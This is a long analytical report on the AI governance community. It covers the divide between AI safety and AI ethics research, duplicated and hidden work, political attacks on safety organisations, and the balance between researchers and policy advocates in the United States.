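Researchers can engage with another field's work without coauthoring papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this engagement in 3,555 papers, about half from the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT and half from safety research, including preprints. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They also scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their scores substantially agreed with the model's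 after they reviewed its reasons for the scores they disputed.

Most of the safety and ethics papers (95.4 per cent) were classed as not engaging with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 seriously combined them and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's approach. Safety papers were more likely than ethics papers to mention the other field, but usually in passing.

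A "disengaged" paper is not necessarily hostile. A paper on measuring bias in a hiring program has no particular reason to discuss extinction, and most papers in any science don't discuss neighbouring fields. The small number of attacks suggests that only a minority of researchers take part in the public quarrel, or at least that most leave it out of their papers.

Safety and ethics research overlap most often on values. Some papers use a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to explore an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. The two fields almost never overlap on technical robustness. About a fifth of disengaged papers dealt with making models withstand attacks, but none of the 59 papers that combined the fields did.

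### How far this applies to governance

Neither study sampled the governance community directly. Roytburg and Miller excluded journals, preprints and industry reports, and many people in governance write for think tanks, law reviews or legislators instead of machine-learning conferences. Their search terms also suited the community poorly, because they classed "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics terms but "existential risk" and "AI arms race" as safety terms. A paper on regulating existential risk would count as mixed even if its author had never worked with anyone in AI ethics.

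Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers. The 25 in governance reported collaborating across disciplines significantly more often than technical researchers did. Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed about how severe four AI risks were, and rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. However, the survey recruited mostly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so it probably overstates the goodwill between the two groups.

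The division appears in governance research as a difference of emphasis. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worry about weak rules and poor international coordination. Ethics papers concentrate on liability and accountability, and safety papers on reliability and misuse. For example, a legislator drafting a bill on models that anyone can download has to weigh two concerns. A safety researcher may want to restrict access to prevent misuse, while an ethics researcher may worry that restrictions leave a few companies in control.

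### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of safety research argue that attention, money and legislative time are limited, and that speculation about extinction uses up too much of all three. An article in Noema says such speculation could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, described talk of existential risk as fearmongering and called for "serious discussion about actual risks". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned policymakers against distraction but accepted that catastrophe was possible. The same article says neither side of the argument adequately described the harm AI could do in poorer countries.

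A critic can make this argument without dismissing long-term risks. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which takes short- and long-term risks seriously but thinks extreme claims about superintelligence lead to worse policy.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

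Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also pointed out that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They accepted that some trade-offs exist, since someone worried about extinction might see no use in spending money to clean training data of bias.

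The Californian example is weaker than it looks. Legislators spent time on the bill before the governor vetoed it, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time. Swoboda and colleagues also cite continued funding for ethics organisations, but those organisations might have received more if donors had heard less about extinction. One member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Critics of safety research may want to check the choice of examples for that reason, though the affiliation doesn't invalidate the reasoning.

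### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the argument. In 2024 they ran three online experiments, with 3,000 people in the United States, 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

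Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Reading about these risks did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. In the first experiment, they even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. Across all groups in the largest experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

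In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence against a large and consistent effect on readers, but they do not rule out a small one.

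The experiments also tell us little about institutions. A person can rate two risks nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the open questions. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. By contrast, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. To test that claim properly, researchers would have to track grants and legislative calendars over several years.

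### Whether ethics proposals are too hard to implement

Safety researchers and engineers, for their part, complain that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems and that their recommendations can be hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the *scoping argument*. For example, an engineer who hears that a chatbot should be more "just" or "inclusive" may not know what to change.

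This is fair criticism of some statements of principle, but not of the whole field. Ethics researchers have produced tests for bias, standard documents describing what a dataset contains, and "model cards" that explain what a model is for and where it performs badly. Some of their proposals are meant for legislators rather than engineers. A right to appeal against an automated decision requires a law and an office to hear appeals, and may be easier to write into law than a requirement that AI be "aligned". Safety researchers also struggle to define the human values they want models to follow.

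### Three proposed remedies

Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks, venues and methods. They did not test any of these, so the evidence on them comes from other work.

A shared benchmark would score a model on both fields' concerns. It might test whether the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups of people fairly. Measuring these together is useful because fixing one problem can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that some methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. They also found that researchers in both fields question whether existing tests measure what they are supposed to. A joint benchmark would not solve that problem by itself, because combining two arbitrary scores would not improve either. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that a score from 0 to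 100 can be "totally arbitrary".

Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral consortia (conference sessions for PhD students). These would require technical and social scientists to write together, and reviewers from both sides would assess the work. The interviews by Bo and colleagues suggest that access to people is an obstacle. One academic who works mainly on normative questions found it hard to connect experts in human-centred AI with people interested in the subject. But a shared venue may not be enough. One interviewee said that safety groups "have money and presence" at the conference where Bo and colleagues found most of their participants, and another said that attempts to bring the fields together there "didn't quite work this year". These are the opinions of two people, but they support the case for requiring joint work rather than only inviting it.

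The two fields could share methods. Safety researchers have developed ways to inspect a model's internal workings, which could help an auditor find the source of a biased decision. Ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in design, which could help safety researchers decide whose values a model should follow. This remedy has the most evidence of feasibility, since some of the 59 papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified already do something similar. Nobody has shown that such papers lead to safer or fairer systems, or that their authors keep working across the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also doubt that the two communities should merge, because separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would weaken.

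## What it costs when people cannot see each other's work

Separate groups of researchers can still learn from one another if each can find out what the other has done, but in the governance community this is often difficult. In 2022, when the whole field had only about a hundred people, Maas wrote that many researchers did not know what their colleagues were working on. He based this on his own knowledge of the field, and nobody appears to have tested it with a survey since. The harm from this ignorance is easy to explain but hard to measure, and much of the evidence comes from one person's experience or a rough estimate.

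### Work that stays in private documents

Researchers often share early drafts as Google Docs with people they know. If a reader points out a fatal flaw in the margin and the author drops the idea, the next person to think of it will have to discover the flaw again, because the author published neither the draft nor the objection. *The problem with Google Docs*, by one of the program's creators, argues that people's conversations about a document become disconnected from it, which helps explain why good information about AI is hard to find.

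*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a post about technical safety research, says informal networks for sharing documents are difficult to expand safely. Authors have to trust every new reader, so they tend to share sensitive drafts with people they already know.

Maas guessed that *Advanced AI governance* captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many questions, which gives some idea of how much goes unseen. The rest includes published work he overlooked as well as private drafts, so it is not an estimate of how much was unpublished.

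Even so, the figure shows how easily someone could repeat a project by accident. Suppose a search finds 70 per cent of existing work. If one other person is already pursuing a researcher's idea, the researcher has a 30 per cent chance of missing that project. If three people are pursuing it separately, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. This assumes every project is equally easy to find, which is unlikely because people working on dangerous subjects have more reason to keep quiet. Most researchers would also find less than Maas did, since few would search so widely before starting a single paper.

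Hidden work can also look like a gap in the literature. Maas listed some topics without a source, explaining that he had found little work on them or had missed it, which suggested room for more. For example, he named boycotts and divestment as tools for campaigners but cited nothing on them. A student could reasonably set out to write the first study, even if several campaign groups had already written internal memos about them.

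### A project that somebody else had already started

*So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* gives a first-hand account of duplicated work. Its author, who had a background in policy and international relations, followed common advice to start a useful project instead of applying for jobs. They read project descriptions from two fellowship programmes, contacted researchers, and chose a question about the governance of AI and biosecurity from a published list.

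The author then defined the scope of the study and mapped the relevant regulations, while continuing to talk to experts. The author learned only after planning the whole project that someone at another organisation was already working on a nearly identical topic. That work was not public, and none of the experts had known about it. Each could describe their own research, but nobody had a view of the whole field.

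Aaron Scher, who was hiring AI governance researchers at the time, was less worried about duplication. He replied that most academic fields probably coordinate less between organisations than AI governance does, and that several teams working separately on one question often produce better results overall. He would not hold it against applicants if their work resembled something released at the same time, as long as it made a new contribution. The author answered that this project was still being planned and would not have added anything distinct.

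Scher's point applies better to some work than to other work. Two independent forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive are more informative than one, especially in a field where a few people's opinions influence many others. But two people who separately compile the same list of regulations mostly waste one person's time. Parallel studies also have to be shared eventually so that others can compare their results.

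The author acknowledged that the experience might have been bad luck, and one case cannot show how common such duplication is. No published survey seems to measure it. Fellowship programmes could ask participants whether they dropped or changed a project because someone else was already doing it. This would still undercount duplication, because some people never find out that they have repeated another person's work.

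### Searches that miss the right papers

People can miss published papers they need because writers use so many names for advanced AI. Searching for every name mixes together papers on different concepts, because the terms are not synonyms.

"Comprehensive AI services", for instance, refers to many specialised systems that together can do a wide range of tasks. A rule designed for a single superintelligent machine might not work for them. A wide search returns papers about different technologies, so the reader has to work out which conclusions still apply.

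Even a very wide search can miss relevant work. Roytburg and Miller's long list of ethics terms missed a fifth of known ethics papers, and few people use a hundred terms to check whether an idea is new.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Two papers can look like duplicates when their authors disagree about something fundamental. Around 2019, a LessWrong writer gained access to a small sample of private documents on AI strategy and noticed that governance researchers and technical safety researchers meant different things by "global coordination". The governance documents all seemed to assume that developers could make AGI both safe and competitive if they spent a reasonable amount on safety. On that assumption, the main task was to stop developers from cutting that spending to win a race.

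Many technical researchers doubted that any feasible amount of safety spending would be enough. They thought governments might eventually have to coordinate to limit or stop the development of AI. Both groups could have published papers called "international coordination on AI safety", but an agreement on minimum safety spending would not have satisfied the technical researchers.

The writer also knew of someone who had left a safety organisation partly because they had come to think that safe, competitive AI was too difficult to achieve. Another researcher said privately that they had little idea how their work would help achieve it. Neither seemed to have said so publicly. If doubts like these stay private, governance researchers who rely on published work will overestimate how confident technical experts are. This was a small sample from several years ago. Another reader said it matched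 their experience, which adds only a little support.

Groups can also mistake agreement for disagreement. Suppose one group wants to ban new models until their developers can prove them safe, while another wants a licensing system with a safety test that no current developer could pass. The first proposal sounds like a campaign to halt AI and the second like ordinary regulation, but both would stop the same models. The groups might spend months arguing about strategy before noticing this.

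### What newcomers pay

People who work at an established organisation can ask colleagues what others have tried. Newcomers bear the research debt, because they have to reconstruct this from papers, forum posts and conversations. *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* argues that knowing which projects are worth doing depends on professional networks and access to research before publication. Both usually come with a salaried job in the field, and people trying to get such a job also have to fund the time they spend looking.

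The author described a similar circularity in fellowships, where applicants often have to show earlier work. They need guidance to produce that work, and fellowships are one of the main places to get it. Scher thought that independent researchers could start with hackathons, which take much less time. He also said that junior people who asked him for feedback had usually spent less than half an hour on their idea. Some apparent research debt may therefore be ordinary preparation that newcomers have not done.

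A rough calculation shows why the rest still matters. Training programmes may produce around 500 people a year for governance and policy work. If each of them spends one month finding and piecing together material that somebody could have organised for them, that adds up to about 42 years of work every year, slightly more than GovAI's 40 full-time staff do in a year. The one month is an assumption, deliberately lower than the several months Dafoe warned it could take to get up to speed.

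Research debt probably affects experienced outsiders most. A recent graduate may have three months for a fellowship, but a civil servant with a family and a mortgage is less likely to spend weeks on unpaid research that might duplicate someone else's. This could worsen the community's shortage of senior staff.

### What officials see

Officials have less time than newcomers to learn who believes what. A minister's adviser who hears the same proposal from five organisations cannot easily tell whether all five reached it independently or four copied it from the fifth. The adviser also cannot tell which groups would be satisfied if the proposal became law and which would ask for a ban the next year.

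Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that policymakers tend to see AI safety groups as a single bloc, and that the differences between them are hard to see from outside. One group's mistake can therefore damage the reputation of others. His example is the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some organisations campaigned hard for it, but the backlash affected most safety groups.

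Leicht suggests that groups should sometimes criticise one another's bills and arguments in public, so that outsiders can see where they differ. He follows AI policy closely, but he does not quote any policymakers or cite a survey of them. Asking legislative staff to match a dozen organisations with their positions would be a useful test. If the staff did poorly, that would support his claim much better than the community's own impressions.

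### How many pairs have to keep in touch

Growth makes it harder for organisations to keep track of one another because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of organisations. McAleese's list includes 25 organisations founded by the end of 2022 and 45 founded by September 2025. Since *n* organisations form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the number of pairs more than tripled, from 300 to 990.

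This is an upper limit on the number of pairs of organisations that need to keep in touch, because most pairs have little reason to talk regularly. A group working on European technical standards can usually ignore a campaign in Illinois. If each organisation needed regular contact with only eight others, 45 organisations would need 180 links (45 × 8 ÷ 2), less than a fifth of the maximum. The number of links would also grow only in proportion to the number of organisations.

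But an organisation has to know something about the other 44 to choose the right eight. A shared index makes this easier. Each organisation writes one entry about its current projects and assumptions, so 45 entries can replace 990 exchanges of basic information. People would still need to talk after finding each other.

An index also needs frequent updates. *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* warns that an old list of project ideas can cause duplication, because several newcomers may pick the same question without knowing someone has already answered it. One commenter suggested that people who claim a project should post a short update every three weeks or lose their claim. This would keep the list current, though busy researchers might decide it was not worth the trouble.

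### Good reasons to keep quiet

Some information is dangerous to publish. A researcher who wants stricter controls on biological AI tools may need to explain to legislators how someone could misuse them, and the same explanation could help a terrorist. Sharing such information privately with many people is also risky, because any one of them can release it. Suppose each reader independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a document is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is then about 40 per cent with ten readers and 92 per cent with 50. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

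Private advice can also be more candid. An official may want to test an unpopular idea before deciding whether to support it, and would stop consulting an adviser who published every conversation. Staff seconded to a ministry must also keep its confidences, even if the information would help their former colleagues.

These arguments justify hiding the contents of some work, but often not its existence. A one-line notice that someone was studying the governance of AI and biosecurity would have saved a great deal of effort on the duplicated project without revealing any results. There are exceptions, since a title can point to a new way of causing harm, and a minister may want to keep an ongoing review secret.

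The other common reason for discretion is fear of political attack, which may make an organisation want to hide its existence, or at least its interest in catastrophic risk.

### Senator Cruz's complaint about GovAI

On 21 November 2024, the Texas senator Ted Cruz asked the US Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations trying to influence American AI policy had failed to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. His main example was GovAI, which is based in Britain. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and was about to become its chairman.

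In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Senator Ted Cruz said GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI, lobbied policymakers in Washington and apparently helped shape draft federal guidance that cited it several times. It was also hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz described its American branch as a shell with a "virtual office" and said it seemed to focus on left-wing social policy, pointing to its concern about unemployment and inequality.

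Cruz wanted any registration documents and correspondence with GovAI by 12 December, FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reported. The department did not immediately say whether it would reply. GovAI told reporters that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

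His legal argument was not entirely clear. The law he quoted requires people who act for a foreign principal to register, but he described GovAI as the principal. If so, the duty to register might fall on whoever acted for GovAI in the United States, such as its American branch. A senator's letter is an accusation and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

The episode gave other organisations a reason to avoid attention. Cruz used GovAI's comments, speeches and partnerships against it, and a less active group would have given him less material. But GovAI could not have advised the Senate without speaking to senators, and greater secrecy would have been a poor defence against Cruz's accusation that it disclosed too little about its work.

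Pressure for disclosure continued in 2026, when the Texas congressman Lance Gooden asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy, this time by groups linked to China. *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*, published by his office, also mentions his bill to make think tanks disclose large contributions from foreign governments and political parties. If the bill passed, some organisations would have less choice about how much to reveal.

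### Whether a low profile works

Jason Green-Lowe, head of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, thinks keeping a low profile is a mistake. He says some organisations that appear to focus on catastrophic AI risks present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests, while others just want to avoid controversy or an attack from someone like Cruz.

He argues that the disguise fails either way. If politicians believe a group is an ordinary national security think tank, they have no special reason to call it in an AI emergency, since Washington has thousands of other policy professionals, often with better connections. If they see through the disguise, they will not trust the group. He adds that anyone who explains the dangers of AI clearly enough to persuade people will also reveal what they are working on.

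This argument is persuasive for groups that want to be known for their views on AI, but weaker for a general think tank that really does study many subjects. An official might call such a think tank about chip exports because it has advised on trade for decades, and its AI specialists could then influence the answer. Green-Lowe does not cite a case in which officials ignored or distrusted a group because of its low profile.

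Later events offer some evidence on whether discretion protects anyone. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* says two people from the Center for AI Safety set up the legal entity that became Humans First, a campaign aimed at conservatives. The center also reportedly gave it a loan. Those connections then became news. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* cited a conservative group's claim that effective altruists had hired Republican-connected lobbyists to provide "cover". This resembles what Green-Lowe warned would happen when people see through a disguise, but hiring Republicans to talk to Republicans is normal in Washington and does not show that anyone was hiding.

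Critics have also become good at tracing connections. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, used forum accounts, conference appearances, job histories and political donations to link AI safety groups to one another. Shared funders and former employers do not prove that people coordinated a campaign. Opponents can find such links whether or not an organisation publishes a list of its projects, though someone who favours discretion could say that openness supplied the evidence. Colleagues looking for related work have much less reason to search donation records, so discretion may hide more from them than from determined critics.

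The attacks became harsher in September 2026. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo circulating in the White House accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". A political adviser to President Trump from outside the White House wrote the memo, which named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the movement's builders, though Amodei denies being a member. Senior defence officials also criticised the movement in public.

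These attacks may not have reduced public concern about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and says that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The attacks could still harm an organisation that depends on the administration for meetings or contracts, even one the public agrees with. Zachary Robinson, who leads the Centre for Effective Altruism, sees the attention as a chance to explain the movement's ideas more openly, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). His organisation exists to promote effective altruism, so it has less to gain from silence than a think tank that wants to work with both parties.

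Green-Lowe compiled a list of the people and organisations working on AI governance in the United States to compare the numbers of researchers and advocates, but he did not publish it. All the information was already public, and he said anyone could reproduce the list in a few hours. He did not think publishing it would cause much inconvenience, but he expected an argument about privacy to distract readers from his main point. He offered instead to consider sharing the list with people who emailed him under their real names and explained why they needed it. He would ask anyone he did not know to schedule a video call first.

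This was a reasonable way to avoid a quarrel, but it made his count harder to check. When McAleese published his table, readers soon found missing organisations and doubtful headcounts. Green-Lowe did give a figure for GovAI, which he left out of his American total. He counted 32 full-time-equivalent research positions there, almost twice the 17 people GovAI reported on its research team in 2025. In his American count, he treated anyone with a title such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher. If he did the same for GovAI, that may explain the difference, but readers of his public post cannot check whom he included.

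## What it costs when groups do not act together

Groups that know all about one another's work can still produce bad results collectively. They may leave a *gap*, where nobody does a job they all need done. They may *collide*, with one group's campaign undoing another's. Or one group may take a *rash solo step* that harms others who would have advised against it.

### More researchers than advocates

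Green-Lowe compiled his unpublished list to show that researchers outnumber advocates in American AI governance. In 2025, he counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He counted as advocates people whose job is to persuade officials or the public, with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director".

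He worked from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He divided managers, fundraisers and support staff between the two categories by their organisation's work, and counted anyone who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI as half a person. He left out government employees, most university professors, technical safety researchers, field-builders and anyone who seemed to want no AI governance at all.

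Some of these choices affect the ratio slightly. Green-Lowe excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly measures and forecasts AI progress. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. He also excluded the ten people at his own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower it to 3.1.

Counting people by job title is a bigger problem, because a policy analyst who briefs congressional staff every week counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by supposing that 200 researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals. That would add the equivalent of ten advocates and subtract 20 researchers, making the ratio of researchers to advocates about 180 to 65, or 2.8. But the tenth is a guess, and nobody has surveyed researchers on how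 they spend their time.

Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress and wrote model legislation, closed after most of the large AI safety donors declined to fund it. An advocate who has just lost his funding is likely to think donors undervalue advocacy, though he may be right.

His accounts of meetings in Washington are harder to dismiss. In December 2024, he met people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Someone could have explained both points to these offices without doing new research.

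### How many researchers an advocate can use

Green-Lowe's main argument is that the value of support staff depends on how many people they support. On a building site with 1,000 workers, it makes sense to employ a surveyor who helps everyone put the houses in the right place. If there are only two workers, the second should probably help build instead of surveying.

He ranks jobs in AI governance by how directly they change what AI companies do. Officials make and enforce rules, advocates persuade the officials, and drafters write text for the advocates to promote. Commentators improve the drafts or suggest new ones, and theorists give the commentators concepts and forecasts. Each group mainly helps the one before it, so he thinks it should be the smaller of the two. He thinks perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the community should draft policies and most of the rest should promote them.

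A simple model shows how much research would have to help for the 2025 ratio to be right. Suppose *A* advocates and *R* researchers together achieve *A* × *R*<sup>β</sup>. Doubling the number of advocates doubles output, and β measures how much more each advocate achieves when there is more research to use.

Suppose the total number of people is fixed. Moving one person from research to advocacy raises output by a fraction of about 1/*A* through the added advocacy and lowers it by about β/*R* through the lost research. The split is best when these are equal, so *R*/*A* = β. The table applies this ratio to Green-Lowe's 258.25 people.

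| β | Effect on each advocate of doubling the research | Best number of researchers per advocate | Extra output from moving to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as effective | 0.5 | 101% |
| 1 | Twice as effective | 1 | 48% |
| 3.6 | 12 times as effective | 3.6 | None |

A ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate is therefore best only if doubling the research makes every advocate about 12 times as effective. This is hard to believe, since the second paper on a policy usually adds less than the first. If β is 1, an extra advocate was worth 3.6 extra researchers in 2025.

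The model leaves out several things that favour research, including how long it lasts. An advocate may have to start again when a legislator's assistant changes jobs, but a good paper can be useful for years. This is a better argument for doing research *first* than for keeping a high ratio forever. If every paper stays useful for ten years, advocates eventually have ten times as much research to use however the community divides its staff, and the best ratio is still β. Green-Lowe believes the early research is finished, so he could accept this point and still want the community to hire advocates now.

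A more serious omission is that researchers can reach some users of their work without advocates. GovAI's staff helped write the European Union's code of practice, and companies consult researchers about safety policies. Green-Lowe's count also leaves out officials who read research as part of their jobs. Counting 100 such officials on the advocates' side would lower the ratio from 3.6 to 1.3.

Green-Lowe points out that the best advocates tend to enjoy meeting strangers and can quickly tell what those strangers care about, traits that are uncommon among people who have chosen to read and write alone. That weakens his own proposal to move as many researchers as possible into advocacy. Changing whom organisations hire next would be easier.

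### What happened to the orphaned policies

Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies to show the harm caused by the gap. Researchers had proposed each one, sometimes years earlier, but to his knowledge nobody had worked out the details and taken the proposal to someone who could act on it.

Drafting a bill often reveals problems that a research paper can avoid. When the Center for AI Policy showed its model bill to people, they kept asking which department would run the proposed office. Its staff had to study the departments and talk to officials, and learned that the federal standards agency did not want to enforce AI safety rules. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

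The table compares what Green-Lowe found missing in 2025 with the position in late 2026.

| Policy | What was missing in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, under which companies promise to share most of the profits from transformative AI | Wording for a company's charter | No company appears to have adopted one |
| Antitrust waiver for companies that agree on safety standards | A letter for the Justice Department to sign | No waiver appears to exist |
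| Strict liability for harm from AI | Wording for each state | Senators introduced a federal product liability bill in September 2025 |
| Visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation | Policy moved the other way, with a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers |
| Compulsory insurance | Minimum cover and permitted exclusions | No American law appears to require it |
| Public grants for safety research | An amount and a programme | House members proposed more money for the federal AI standards centre, which is not the same thing |
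| International crisis hotline | A plan for staffing and authority | The United States announced an AI incident channel with China |
| Monitoring of computing power | Inspectors, penalties and costs | A bill on the location of exported chips covers part of this |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | A treaty text and an American ban | Draft treaty texts exist, but no treaty |
| Industry standards | Public promises and scorecards | Three states require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois adds audits |
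| Researchers' access to models | Minimum terms and a public pledge | Illinois provides for auditors, but not for independent researchers |

Governments have therefore acted on two of the eleven, the hotline and industry standards, though not always in the way Green-Lowe suggested. Lawmakers or diplomats have drafted at least part of four more. The other five have made little visible progress.

He was also wrong about one of them. He thought that no country had drafted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but a group of states had submitted a draft protocol to the relevant United Nations convention in 2023. His mistake is an example of the community's limited knowledge of work outside it, and a reason to treat "nobody has done this" as a guess.

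The hotline shows that an orphaned policy can be adopted without the community's advocates. Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the hotline for incidents came out of the same summit. Two presidents can agree in a day to something a think tank could not secure in years, but somebody still has to decide who answers the phone and what they may do. Green-Lowe had wanted a researcher to work out those details.

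The antitrust waiver could soon matter too. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him in September. Competitors who agreed to slow down together might face an antitrust case, so a letter that seemed academic in 2025 would now be useful.

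Drafts in general are less scarce than before. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced or announced bills to audit developers, require them to be able to shut down their systems, track AI agents and ban superintelligence. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) says another proposal would give the federal standards centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Congress had passed none of these.

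### What researchers and funders replied

One reader of Green-Lowe's list, who was not a policy professional, thought the community was right to propose far more policies than it drafts. The reader argued that a few policies probably matter much more than the rest, and that some promising ones turn out to be useless or harmful, so people should discard many at each stage. The reader thought only three of the eleven were clearly good and important: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and the monitoring of computing power.

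Green-Lowe agreed that the community could reasonably produce five or ten times as many ideas as drafts. He objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on ideas as on drafting, because suggesting a policy should be quick and drafting it is slow. Neither of them knew of an organisation that specialised in choosing the best general proposals and turning them into legislation.

Funders have said less in public. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus even on whether hastening AI development was good or bad, which was a reason to fund research before campaigns. By 2023, he tentatively supported several policies. Green-Lowe argued that by 2025 there was no excuse for still being tentative, because almost any moderate safety rule would be better than none.

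He blamed the funders' own backgrounds. He searched public biographies for political experience among the people who award AI safety grants at five large funders. Counting some people as half an expert and others as 15 per cent of one, he arrived at the equivalent of five advocacy experts and 19 researchers. That is 3.8 researchers for each advocacy expert, close to the 3.6 he had found among the people they might fund.

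The similarity between the two ratios suggests a link, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. American tax law could also explain the imbalance. Most of the community's research depends on charitable donations, and charities can legally spend only a limited amount on lobbying. Even a foundation staffed entirely by former lobbyists would find it easier to fund a report than a campaign. Green-Lowe mentions this restriction when he advises researchers on how to write, but does not consider how much of the imbalance it explains.

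He sent his criticism to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but he felt that none answered the main point. One grant manager replied that public complaints like his could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Two of the funders had already started looking for such people. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June.

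### Whether political will is the bottleneck

The argument came up again in the summer of 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a LessWrong post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, and warned readers to discount his view for that reason.

Segerie also wrote that the United States had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. This ratio comes from Green-Lowe's counts of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, which Segerie credits in a footnote, so it doesn't independently confirm Green-Lowe's figure. Segerie then applied the ratio to McAleese's total of about 500 people to conclude that only a fifth of the field was "knocking on doors". That total is worldwide and includes government staff whom Green-Lowe had left out.

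Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2025, so it may be out of date. Political groups that care about AI safety have since spent a great deal of money, mostly on elections. Segerie doubts that election advertising reaches the few hundred or few thousand officials, advisers and journalists who most influence AI policy.

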